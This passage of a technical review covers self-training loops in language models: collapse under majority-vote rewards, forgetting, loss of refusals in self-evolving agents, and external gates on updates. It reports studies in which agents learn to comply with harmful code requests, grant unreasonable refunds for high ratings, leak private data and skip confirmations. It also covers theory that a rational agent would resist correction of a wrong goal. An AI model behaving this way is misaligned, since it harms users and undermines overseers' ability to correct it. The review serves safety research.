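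True labels still worked better. On MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, the accuracy of a vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. The errors of successive rounds also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The run lasted only 20 rounds of 256 questions each, while the declines on DAPO came after hundreds of rounds. The two findings are compatible because once a model gives the same answer to many different questions, its errors share a direction and no longer cancel.

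### Paying for rare answers

One defence against collapse is to reward exploration, for instance with a bonus for answers that few attempts gave. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large the bonus has to be for a single question. Suppose that all but one of G attempts agree. The majority-vote reward gives the odd one out 1 point less than the others. Let the bonus be −c times the natural logarithm of an answer's share of the attempts. The odd one out has a share of 1/G and the others have (G − 1)/G, so its bonus is larger by c log(G − 1). The rare answer gains ground only if this outweighs the lost point, which requires

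c > 1 / log(G − 1).

The threshold is 0.514 for 8 attempts and 0.241 for 64. It also depends on where the bonus enters the calculation. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. When nearly all attempts agree, the standard deviation is small, so the division magnifies the vote reward. A bonus added after the division therefore needs to be about two to three times as large as one added before it.

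Preventing one answer from taking over requires less exploration early on, when its share is still small. Hwang and Hwang show this with a different method, which pulls the probabilities of n possible answers towards equality. The reward is the chance that another attempt gives the same answer. If the strength of the pull is below 1/n, the answer that leads at the start almost always takes over. Above n/(4(n − 1)), no answer can stay dominant. Between the two, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. If one answer leads with a share M below one half and the others are equally likely, the strength must be above M(1 − M) × n/(n − 1) to hold the leader back. With ten answers, that is 0.18 for a leader at 20% and 0.28 for a leader close to 50%.

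The rare-answer bonus was tested with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, chosen so that the initial vote was wrong on half of them. After 200 rounds without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the counted problems had collapsed onto a single answer, depending on the random seed. A bonus of strength 0.6 applied before the division cut this to at most 2%. The same bonus applied after the division left it at 62% to 77%, which matches the theory.

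The bonus prevented collapse but removed nearly all of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Vote training raised that accuracy from 35.4% to 48.1% without the bonus, but only to 36.5% with it. With the bonus, at least one of 32 attempts was right on 71.0% of the problems, compared with 56.1% without it. When a separate model trained to grade reasoning picked the best of 32 attempts, vote training lowered accuracy on these problems from 60.3% to 56.9% with the bonus and to 52.6% without it.

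The bonus can't correct a wrong majority either. Hwang and Hwang prove that, on a single question, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking, so it affects how firmly the model settles on an answer but not which one.

### What separates a gain from a collapse

Training length explains much of the difference between these results, but runs of equal length can also end differently. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 rounds on random subsets of DAPO. The model collapsed with 512 or more problems but stayed stable with 32 or 128, even though it went over each of the 32 problems 600 times. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set the attempts soon agree on every problem. All attempts at a problem then earn the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn from, and the updates fade. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the attempts differ,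 so the pressure towards agreement continues until giving the same answer to every problem becomes the easiest solution. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) also attributes the collapse to problems influencing one another through shared weights, and derives a size threshold for it.

In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 problems whose votes were almost entirely wrong did no visible harm, and accuracy on two other tests rose. Some of that gain may have little to do with the votes, because Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

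Training on easier problems also helps. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO and saw no collapse in three passes, with test scores close to those from training on the full set with true answers. They could identify the easy problems without an answer key by checking how much the original model's attempts at each one agreed. Agreement soon reached about 90%, so the model had little to gain by gaming the reward. They caution that longer training might still end in collapse.

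The model's earlier training also matters. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, training on majority votes helped only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and a confidence reward led to collapse in every setting. They then trained Llama3.2-3B further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and 43,500 problems with full reasoning, after which vote training improved it substantially. The same preparation did not work when final solutions replaced the reasoning.

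Another remedy is to keep the labels fixed during training. Shafayat and colleagues took one set of votes from the original model and used it throughout. These labels contained all of that model's mistakes, but answering 1 to every problem no longer earned a high reward, because each problem had its own fixed label. Training was much more stable, with results comparable to those from fresh votes. Fixed labels may slow learning, however. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced far less of the update that true labels would give.

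The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, accuracy peaked at nearly the same round on the different test sets, so any one of them could be used to decide when to stop. A held-out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, was enough.

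## How rewriting memory, prompts and weights wears away earlier abilities and safety behaviour

A held-out set of DAPO problems can show that a model is getting worse at similar problems, but not that the same training is making it worse at something else. The weights, memory, prompts and code that a loop rewrites are also used for tasks outside the current batch, so a change can be a real improvement on the current tasks and still damage performance on earlier ones, an effect researchers call interference.

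Suppose an airline's booking agent keeps mishandling refunds on complicated trips, so it adds a rule to check every request twice. It then handles those refunds better, but some simple requests now fail the second check. The change was sensible on the evidence the agent had, and a gate that tested only complicated refunds would have approved it.

### How much damage a small step does

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, calculated the damage from a single small change. Treat the system as a list of numbers R, such as a model's weights, and let L(R) be its average loss, or error, on the old tasks. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new tasks, which points in the direction where that loss rises fastest. Training takes a step of size η the opposite way, from R to R − ηg. For a small step, the old-task loss becomes approximately

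L(R − ηg) ≈ L(R) − η gᵀ∇L(R) + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

The middle term depends on ∇L(R), the slope of the old-task loss at the starting point. Yu and colleagues assume that the system has finished learning the old tasks and sits at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero. The middle term then disappears, and the old-task loss rises by about

(η²/2) gᵀHg.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the loss on earlier tasks rises as the weights move in each direction. Training on new tasks does large damage if it moves the weights in a steep direction, and none if it moves them in a flat one.

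For example, take a system with two numbers, where the old-task loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 0 along the second. If g has length 1 and the step size is 0.01, the new-task loss falls by about 0.01 whichever way g points. The old-task loss rises by 0.01²/2 × 100 = 0.005, half the fall in the new-task loss, if g points along the first number, and doesn't change if g points along the second.

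Halving a step quarters its damage and halves its gain, but when small steps go in the same direction, their total damage grows faster than their number. Ten equal steps move the system ten times as far as one and do a hundred times the damage. The tenth step alone does 19 times as much damage as the first. A test after the first step could therefore find almost no harm, even if continuing in that direction would do a lot.

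The formula can't show an old ability improving, because it assumes that the system starts at the bottom of a valley, where every small move leads upwards or stays level. If the system is still learning the old tasks, the slope is not zero, and for small steps the slope matters more than the curvature. Practice on new tasks may then help with the old ones. The formula also applies only to quantities that can change by tiny amounts. Weights can, but an agent either deletes a note from its memory or keeps it, so for memory, prompts and code the formula is only an analogy.

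### Forgetting in four parts of an agent

Yu and colleagues compared ordinary self-improvement with a version that penalises change. The penalised system minimises the loss on new tasks plus λ times a measure of how much it has altered the parts that earlier tasks rely on. A larger λ protects old abilities better but slows new learning. The penalty steers the search towards less disruptive changes, but it does not accept or reject a finished candidate as a gate would.

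| What the loop rewrites | Old tasks | Stated score before | After, no penalty | After, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple customer-service tasks | None | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Skills (GPT-4o mini) | Algebra | None | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Weights (Llama3.2-3B) | Anatomy questions | None | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Memory (average of six tests) | Three areas of mathematics | 83.9% | 81.6% | 83.3% |

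The gap is largest for workflows, the sequences of prompts and steps that an agent follows. Both arms started from the same workflow, built on simple tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Another model then rewrote it for up to three rounds, based on the workflow's failures on complex tasks. In the penalised arm, the rewriting model also received the original workflow's main objectives, output rules and ways of avoiding failure.

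The 11-point gap between the two arms does not show that either one declined. Yu and colleagues describe the unpenalised workflow as having degraded on simple tasks, but their text and tables give no score for the starting workflow. Neither arm declined if that score was 40%, and both did if it was 60%. The gap could also plausibly be due to chance. Each arm attempted the same 68 simple tasks only once, and the percentages correspond to 27 and 35 successes, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of attempts are independent. A second comparison, with GPT-5 nano, gave a gap of 9 points in the same direction.

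The penalised workflow also did better on the complex tasks, scoring 33.4% against 23.9%. If the other workflow had traded old abilities for new ones, it should have scored higher on them. Yu and colleagues' description suggests that it deteriorated more generally. Repeated repairs added so many validation steps that it rejected valid actions and ended conversations it could have rescued.

For skills, the agent kept a bank of at most 30 written procedures for solving mathematics problems and dropped the least-used ones when the bank was full. It studied algebra, then geometry, then number theory, and the newer procedures gradually pushed out the older ones. For weights, the model used STaR to learn anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. STaR trains only on solutions that reach the known answer, so this loop had an external sample gate. Yu and colleagues still report that accuracy in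 anatomy fell as the later subjects came in. A correct answer about teeth can pass the gate without doing anything to maintain knowledge of anatomy. (A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, ended at 29.4% in anatomy. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so it had little left to lose.)

The memory experiment gives the clearest evidence of decline because it includes a score from before the change. The agent's weights stayed fixed while it added notes about geometry to a memory built on other areas of mathematics. Its score in those other areas fell by 2.3 points, or about 28 answers in 1,200, with a single random seed. The remedy for memory removed most of the loss by protecting notes that the agent had repeatedly found reliable. The remedy for skills likewise checked new procedures before admitting them. Both remedies therefore combined a penalty on change with something close to a sample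 gate.

An overall score can hide forgetting. If an agent learns to solve 12 new tasks and forgets 8 old ones, its score goes up by 4. *SEAGym* (2026), a test environment for self-improving agents, addresses this by running every saved version of an agent on the same 80 training tasks and comparing the results task by task. These replays can also show that a drop in score has a cause other than forgetting. One version solved only 6 of the 80 tasks, but 66 of its attempts had hit software errors, mainly because an update had broken the required order of messages.

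### How agents stop refusing

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malicious code. A gate that counts completed tasks gives no credit for a refusal, so an agent can lose this behaviour while its score rises.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of safety behaviour with RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful software. An attack succeeds if the agent produces the requested software.

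| What the agent rewrote | Refusals before | Refusals after | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

In the memory test, a coding agent spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarising the strategies that worked. With those summaries in front of it, it refused far fewer harmful requests. (Some of its responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.)

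In the workflow test, a search program spent 20 rounds improving how an agent solved ordinary programming problems. The final workflow wrote three solutions and picked one. For harmful requests, it sometimes picked the most detailed solution, which was also the most dangerous. Shao and colleagues had selected this workflow because it scored best on a programming test. Their selection acted as an external update gate, but it let through a version that complied with many more attacks.

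When training changes the weights, the loss tends to be gradual. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked three models from different families under two self-training methods. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at the start. Their refusal rates fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and levelled off at around 70–75% by step 500.

Memory can change behaviour more abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned that refunds earn high ratings. This was one simulation with few test queries, so it shows that a single memory can have this effect, but not how often it does.

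### Why harmless experience can make an agent less safe

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless tasks. Every model then carried out more harmful requests on each of three safety benchmarks.

Memories make a prompt longer, and long prompts can themselves impair a model. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On BrowserART, which gives harmful requests to agents that control a web browser, the percentages of successful attacks were:

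| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |

The content of the memories therefore accounts for nearly all of the increase. A record of a completed task describes how to proceed but almost never gives a reason to stop. Retrieving more of these records at once made GPT-4o even less safe, although each record was harmless on its own.

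Part of the increase reflects greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that some memories had mainly helped the model format its output correctly. On household tasks, this was the main cause in 39% of the cases for Claude-4.5-Sonnet. In those cases, the model had seemed safe partly because it couldn't issue a working command.

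Storing refusals as well as successes limited the rise in successful attacks, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references and not as rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A short round of safety training after self-training also recovered only part of what one model had lost.

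*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents on the same later tasks, one that had updated itself during earlier tasks and one that had not. This shows what the agent would have done without its updates, which a before-and-after test can't. The study tested three models and let the self-updating agent rewrite its instructions, its memory or its tools. In every combination, the self-updating agent broke a safety rule on some later tasks where its partner did not. These failures included revealing private information to someone who did not need it and skipping a required confirmation. The self-updating agents also completed more tasks in all but one comparison.

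Das and colleagues began with safety tests that the agent without updates had passed, then used a program to rewrite the tasks, looking for cases where only the self-updating agent failed. The search therefore accounts for part of the contrast within the pairs, and the experiment doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. The pairs still help trace particular failures to particular updates.

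### Can a closed society of agents stay safe?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that no society of AI agents can improve itself continuously, remain completely isolated and keep its safety properties. (Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.) The argument has four steps:

1. Let π* be the distribution of outputs that human safety standards would favour. The society becomes less safe as its own distribution of outputs moves away from π*.
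2. In an isolated society, the next state depends only on the current one. No new information about π* comes in.
3. Processing cannot create information about something outside the system. The information that the society's state carries about π* can therefore never increase.
4. Each round trains on a finite sample, which may miss rare kinds of safe output. Those outputs then become less likely in the next round, and the society moves away from π*.

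The third step relies on a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, but under that theorem information can also stay the same. A society that keeps an unchanged copy of its safety rules loses no information about them. A second, technical problem is that the theorem concerns mutual information, which measures how much one uncertain quantity reveals about another, but Wang and colleagues define π* as a single fixed distribution. Mutual information with a fixed quantity is always zero, so it cannot decrease.

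The decline itself comes from the fourth step, which is partly an assumption. Wang and colleagues assume that if a round's data contains nothing similar to some kind of safe output, the probability of that output shrinks on average by a fixed fraction, apart from a small sampling term. This is reasonable for a model that counts words, because a word missing from the data disappears from the model. A neural network may or may not keep refusing a kind of request that its new training data never mentions. The experiments on refusals suggest that such losses are common, but common losses do not make safety impossible. The theorem also covers only safe outputs already so rare that a sample will often miss them.

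Their measure of safety also counts lost variety as harm. If a society's agents all refused every harmful request in the same words, the society would have moved away from π* without becoming more dangerous.

Wang and colleagues' proposed remedies include an external verifier, which would be a gate. They also suggest comparing the society with its original model at intervals and going back to a safe saved version if it has drifted too far. A saved version contains no new information, so a society could keep one and still be isolated. Going back might lose some of what the society had learned, but the option suggests that isolation alone does not make decline inevitable.

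Wang and colleagues' evidence from Moltbook consists of striking conversations, including some in which agents adopted an invented religion called Crustafarianism and others in which they discussed destroying human civilisation. Other research contradicts their treatment of the site as a closed society. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write the files that set the agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules. Interviews with users in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) found that people supply the material, direction and constraints behind the posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that the site's most dramatic content, including its religions and anti-human manifestos, came overwhelmingly from agents that showed strong signs of direct human prompting.

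Wang and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with agents built on Qwen3-8B. Over 20 rounds of self-training, the average harmfulness of responses to attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the agents became less accurate on a test of common misconceptions. Agents that changed only their memories became harmful more slowly but lost accuracy faster. The attacks were already quite effective at the start, and the experiment had no gated arm or unchanged control. The test is another example of ungated decline, but 20 rounds on one model can't establish that decline is inevitable.

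### When an agent would keep its goals

In all of these cases, the loss of safety was a side effect. An agent that understood its own code might also change its goals on purpose. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a rational agent would avoid changing its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still pursues them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when that argument holds.

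In their model, an agent acts in the world at each step and also chooses the goal or the decision rule that it will use next. A utility function expresses the goal by scoring each step from 0 to 1. Later steps count for less, by a factor γ per step, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. What the agent does depends on how it evaluates its future:

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects future decisions from | Result |
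|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present or changed self | Adopts a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self | Is indifferent to changes and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its changed self | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug allowing it to set its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent uses the bug because its future self will then assign every outcome the maximum utility. A realistic agent judges the future by its present goal. It foresees that its changed self would no longer try to win, so it does not use the bug.

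Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of the realistic agent still makes the best available choices by the original goal, so the agent works as a perfect gate on its own updates. But if the designers specified the wrong goal, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the agent was supposed to refine its goal through experience, it may also have an incentive to switch that learning off.

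The proof requires an agent that always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if each choice can fall short of the best by a small amount ε. After t steps, the worst possible loss of future value is about

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and an error tolerance ε = 0.01, the loss could reach a tenth of the maximum value by step 45 and all of it by step 67, because the agent discounts distant losses. A loss of 1 that lies 44 steps ahead counts for less than 0.01 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept a change that causes that loss.

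A mistake in the goal does less harm here. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε, its loss is at most about 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in this example. The error does not grow because the agent rejects any change that scores worse on its slightly wrong goal. These are worst cases for an agent that can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects.

The language-model agents in the refusal experiments have no explicit utility function, but they most resemble the ignorant agent. They save a strategy because it helped with the current task, without predicting how it will affect what they later refuse to do.

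## What an external gate changes

With an external gate, the system doesn't have to predict the effects of its own changes, because a fixed rule determines which changes it keeps. In the simplest case, a sample gate filters the training data and the successor reproduces the accepted data exactly.

### Selection as reweighting

Let p(x) be the share of output x among everything the current model produces, and a(x) the chance that the gate accepts it. In the next model,

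new p(x) = p(x) × a(x) / A,

where A is the fraction of all outputs that pass. Outputs that pass more often than average gain share, and the rest lose it.

Suppose the gate passes 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the model starts out right 30% of the time. Of 1,000 answers, 270 right ones and 420 wrong ones pass, so the next model is right 39% of the time. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones starts at 3 to 7 and grows by a factor of 90/60, or 1.5, in every round.

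| Round | Share right | Share right with the pass rates reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 3 | 59% | 11% |
| 4 | 68% | 8% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |

This gate lets through most of the wrong answers, and the model still improves. If the gate's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers were swapped, the model would converge on the wrong answer.

An external gate can favour the right answer while it is still in the minority, whereas a majority vote would strengthen the wrong answers if they all agreed.

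Only the ratio of the two pass rates affects the shares. Rates of 9% and 6% would give the same table, although the system would have to generate ten times as many answers. Rates of 90% and 10% would take the model from 30% to 79% in one round.

Over many rounds, the kind of output with the highest pass rate becomes the most common, however rare it was at first. Suppose 1% of the original answers are wrong but convincing enough that 95% of them pass. The ratio of these answers to right answers grows by about 5.6% each round, so they become as common as right answers after 63 rounds, though the change would be hard to notice after five.

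### How good the gate has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how accurate a gate must be before synthetic data helps. In their model, each example has one of two labels, and the generator gets a fraction p of them wrong. The gate accepts right labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Right labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as

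p < p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

They prove that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the accepted labels matches the best possible classifier on every input if the error rate p is below a threshold p*, and on none if p is above it. The threshold is 50% without a gate and 100% with a perfect one.

The 90%/60% gate has a threshold of 60%. A model that is wrong 70% of the time is above that threshold, so this classifier, which adopts whichever label is more common, would learn the wrong labels. The same gate improved the model in the table because that model copies the proportions in its data. After three rounds of copying, right answers would be in the majority and the classifier would learn those instead. A training method that sharpens strongly can therefore lock in an error that the gate would have removed in a few more rounds.

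Feng and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 200,000 examples of computing eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its answers were within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. The model could often produce a right answer without being able to pick it out. When it generated 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate in only 19.2%.

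New models then trained from scratch on this generator's answers. Without a gate, a model trained on 10 million answers, 50 times the original data, was still worse than the generator. A perfect gate nearly doubled accuracy. Other gates accepted every right answer and some of the wrong ones. With these, the new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which means accepting about 54% of wrong answers. The two-label theory predicts a threshold of 0.80, the generator's error rate, which allows only about 25%. The threshold may have been lower on the real task because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas in a two-label problem all the errors on an example agree.

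A more capable model is not necessarily a better gate. In a second experiment, Llama-2 summarised news articles and several gates chose which summaries to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on its selections worked about as well as training on random ones. Training on Llama-2's own selections produced a model that beat the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn. They also note that the pool included articles Llama-2 had not trained on, which brought in new information. These experiments covered a single round of retraining.

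### Where a gated loop settles

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, followed a gated loop over many rounds. Their system estimates the coefficients θ* of a linear relationship between inputs x and outputs y. The gate works from an estimate of its own, θ_c, and accepts a generated pair if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

To pass, y must be close enough to the value θ_c predicts. The gate's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*, r sets how strict the gate is, and σ_c allows for noise. The system has access only to which pairs passed, not to θ_c.

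A version with a single number shows what happens. The truth is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system estimates the mean from a few real observations and generates a very large sample around its estimate. The gate keeps the values inside a fixed interval, and their average becomes the next estimate. If the first estimate is −0.3, the estimates develop like this:

| Round | No gate | Gate keeps −1 to 1 | Gate keeps −0.8 to 1.2 |
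|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.09 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −0.30 | −0.03 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −0.30 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

When the estimate is too low, the interval cuts off more of the low values than the high ones, so the average of the remaining values is higher. Once the estimate is close to the centre of the interval, each round multiplies its distance from the centre by about 0.29. The ungated estimate stays put only because the samples are very large. With smaller samples it would wander, like the refitted bell curve.

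The second gate is off-centre by 0.2. The error falls from 0.30 to 0.06 after one round, which would look like success if testing stopped there, but it then climbs to 0.20 and stays there. A wider interval with the same centre, from −1.8 to 2.2, multiplies the distance to that centre by about 0.77 per round, so the loop takes longer to reach the same wrong answer. Yi and colleagues prove the general result for their regression model: the estimate converges to θ_c, and strictness affects only the speed. A gated system can therefore settle on a wrong answer, after which its true score no longer changes.

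Filtering helps at first because it reduces variance. An average of n real observations typically misses the truth by 1/√n, in a random direction. The gate pulls every starting estimate towards the same point, which removes much of this randomness but adds a bias if the point is wrong. With the off-centre gate, one round lowers the expected squared error if the system started from fewer than about 45 real observations. After many rounds the error is 0.2 wherever the system started, which is an improvement only if it started from fewer than 25. A system that started from 30 observations therefore has a lower expected squared error after one round, but a higher one after many.

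The estimate converges to θ_c only if the number of accepted samples keeps growing; with a fixed number, it keeps fluctuating around θ_c. The gate also has to reject both values that are too high and values that are too low. If it rejects only those that are too high, the estimate drifts downwards without limit. The single-number version keeps the spread of the bell curve fixed, so its model cannot lose variety. It would lose variety if each round also refitted the spread to the values inside the interval.

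Yi and colleagues also ran the loop with an image generator that started from only 500 handwritten digits. The gate was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and it kept the 10% it rated most realistic for each digit. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. With a gate trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached an FID of 21.17 after 40 rounds, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Gates trained on fewer images led to an early plateau or a decline, and without a gate the digits deteriorated badly. The best gate was trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator, so much of the gain probably came from information passing from the gate to the generator.

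In a third experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries, and the gate kept those that shared the most words with summaries written by people. Over 15 rounds, the gated model improved and then levelled off. The ungated model's score fluctuated around its starting value and did not clearly decline. In both experiments the gate used real data that the ungated arm lacked, so the results show the combined benefit of the gate and that data.

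### When people do the selecting

Image generators often offer several pictures for each prompt, and users keep the one they like. Some of the chosen pictures end up in datasets that train later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model the choice with a reward r(x) for each picture. The chance that a user picks a picture is proportional to e^r(x). If users choose from a large number of pictures, the next model's distribution is

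new p(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r),

which is the reweighting formula again. When users choose from K pictures, the factor cannot exceed K, so with four on offer no picture's share can more than quadruple in a round.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r. Selection can raise the average only while some pictures have higher rewards than others, and it eventually removes those differences. In the end, only pictures with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions as in the starting model. The proof assumes that each successor can learn any distribution exactly, that the reward is fixed and bounded, and that the starting model has some chance of producing a picture with the highest reward.

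They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a classifier standing in for the users. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, nearly all the output was aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in its predicted class, whichever that was. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the output became steadily more unequal.

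Mixing in real pictures kept the classes about equal, while the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far such a loop can move from its reference data, provided selected synthetic pictures make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of pictures in each choice. Their theory assumes honest selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect a loop when attackers corrupted the choices.

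People are also not a fully external gate if the model's output changes their taste. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users come to like what the model shows them. If the model is trained only on users' selections, the loop ends with a single item, and which item depends on an early advantage. With a large enough share of reference data, the loop reaches the same end point from any start.

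### Strictness and guarantees

Yi and colleagues count samples after filtering, so their model doesn't account for the training data lost to a strict gate. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) instead fixes the number of generated answers. Its gate measures each answer's error exactly and accepts answers with errors up to δ. The generator adds random noise of typical size σ to its answers, much as a language model varies its wording.

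Accepted answers teach the model most when the noise happened to cancel the model's own error. If the noise is much smaller than that error, the gate mostly passes questions that the model already answers well, and there is little to learn from them. If δ is small enough compared with σ, and training updates all the parameters, each round multiplies the squared error left from the start by at most

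2(δ/σ)⁴ / 9.

Halving δ makes this factor 16 times smaller. A floor of sampling error remains, which depends on how many answers the system generates. If δ is large compared with σ, even a modest reduction takes many rounds.

Many training methods save compute by updating only some of the parameters. With these methods, the error can fall and then rise as the gate gets stricter, because the frozen parameters contribute errors of their own and fewer samples remain to average them out. Sheen and Zhou saw a similar pattern in real data. Their linear model scored the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, and the gate compared each generated score with a human one. An intermediate threshold gave the lowest error, whether training updated all of the coefficients or half of them. When the number of accepted samples was held constant, a tight threshold did best, which suggests that strict thresholds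 had raised the error mainly by leaving too little data.

Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, go further and train a filter to shrink the error in every round. They prove that if the filter does this, the chance of an error above any given size goes to zero. Their abstract says this works with samples of constant size, but the proof assumes the noise fades over time, which they justify by letting the samples grow. The samples can grow arbitrarily slowly, whereas the ungated theory they build on needs them to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

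The guarantee also depends on knowing the target. Han and colleagues tested the filter on simulated bell curves and trained it by labeling the 70% of points closest to the true mean as good. They acknowledge that the method requires a known type of distribution and a good reference value. Someone who has both can keep a loop near the truth, but in most applications the system is still trying to learn the truth.

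### Cases that never reach the gate

An output with a share of zero stays at zero in the reweighting formula, like a word that has vanished from the training sample, even if the gate would always accept it. Very rare outputs are nearly as hard to recover. If a model produces a valid solution once in a million attempts and makes 100,000 attempts per round, about 90% of rounds contain no valid solution for the gate to accept. An update gate whose tests include the rare case can reject a version that has lost the ability, but it can't restore an ability that no saved version has.

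A neural network may do better than the formula, because what it learns from some answers can carry over to others. How often this recovers a lost case has to be measured.

A gate can also remove rare cases that the model still produces. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* studies institutions, such as hospitals, that cannot share their records and so can compare synthetic data only with their own. A hospital's gate can then reject a valid case as an error because it is rare at that hospital. For bell-curve data and a gate that prefers values near one target, the paper proves that the average moves to the target and the variance falls to zero. Keeping all the old data protects an ungated loop but does not prevent this collapse, because each round adds more data from near the target.

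In the paper's experiments, ten parties held unequal mixtures of real images. In each round, a gate selected a quarter of the generated images to add to the training pool. The table gives the FID after ten rounds (lower is better).

| Selection | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (photographs) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the average local image | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Best match to the variation among local images | 115 | 131 | 92 |
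| Scores from all ten parties combined | 71 | 65 | 69 |

On both sets of photographs, the two gates with a local reference did worse than random selection. They helped with faces. The paper attributes this to faces having so much in common that even a skewed sample captures their basic structure. The two gates also helped when every party held an even mixture of images. The combined scores did best on all three sets, and the parties could produce them without showing one another their real images.

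## How a gate's occasional mistakes add up

An update gate compares each new version with the current one on a limited number of test questions, so every decision is a statistical test that can accept a harmful change or reject a helpful one. A loop may repeat the test hundreds of times, and error rates that would be fine for one decision can then cancel all the progress, even if the test measures exactly what people care about.

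### When improvements become scarce

Suppose every proposed change either adds one point to the true score or takes one away, and the gate passes 80% of the helpful changes and 5% of the harmful ones. For every 1,000 proposals:

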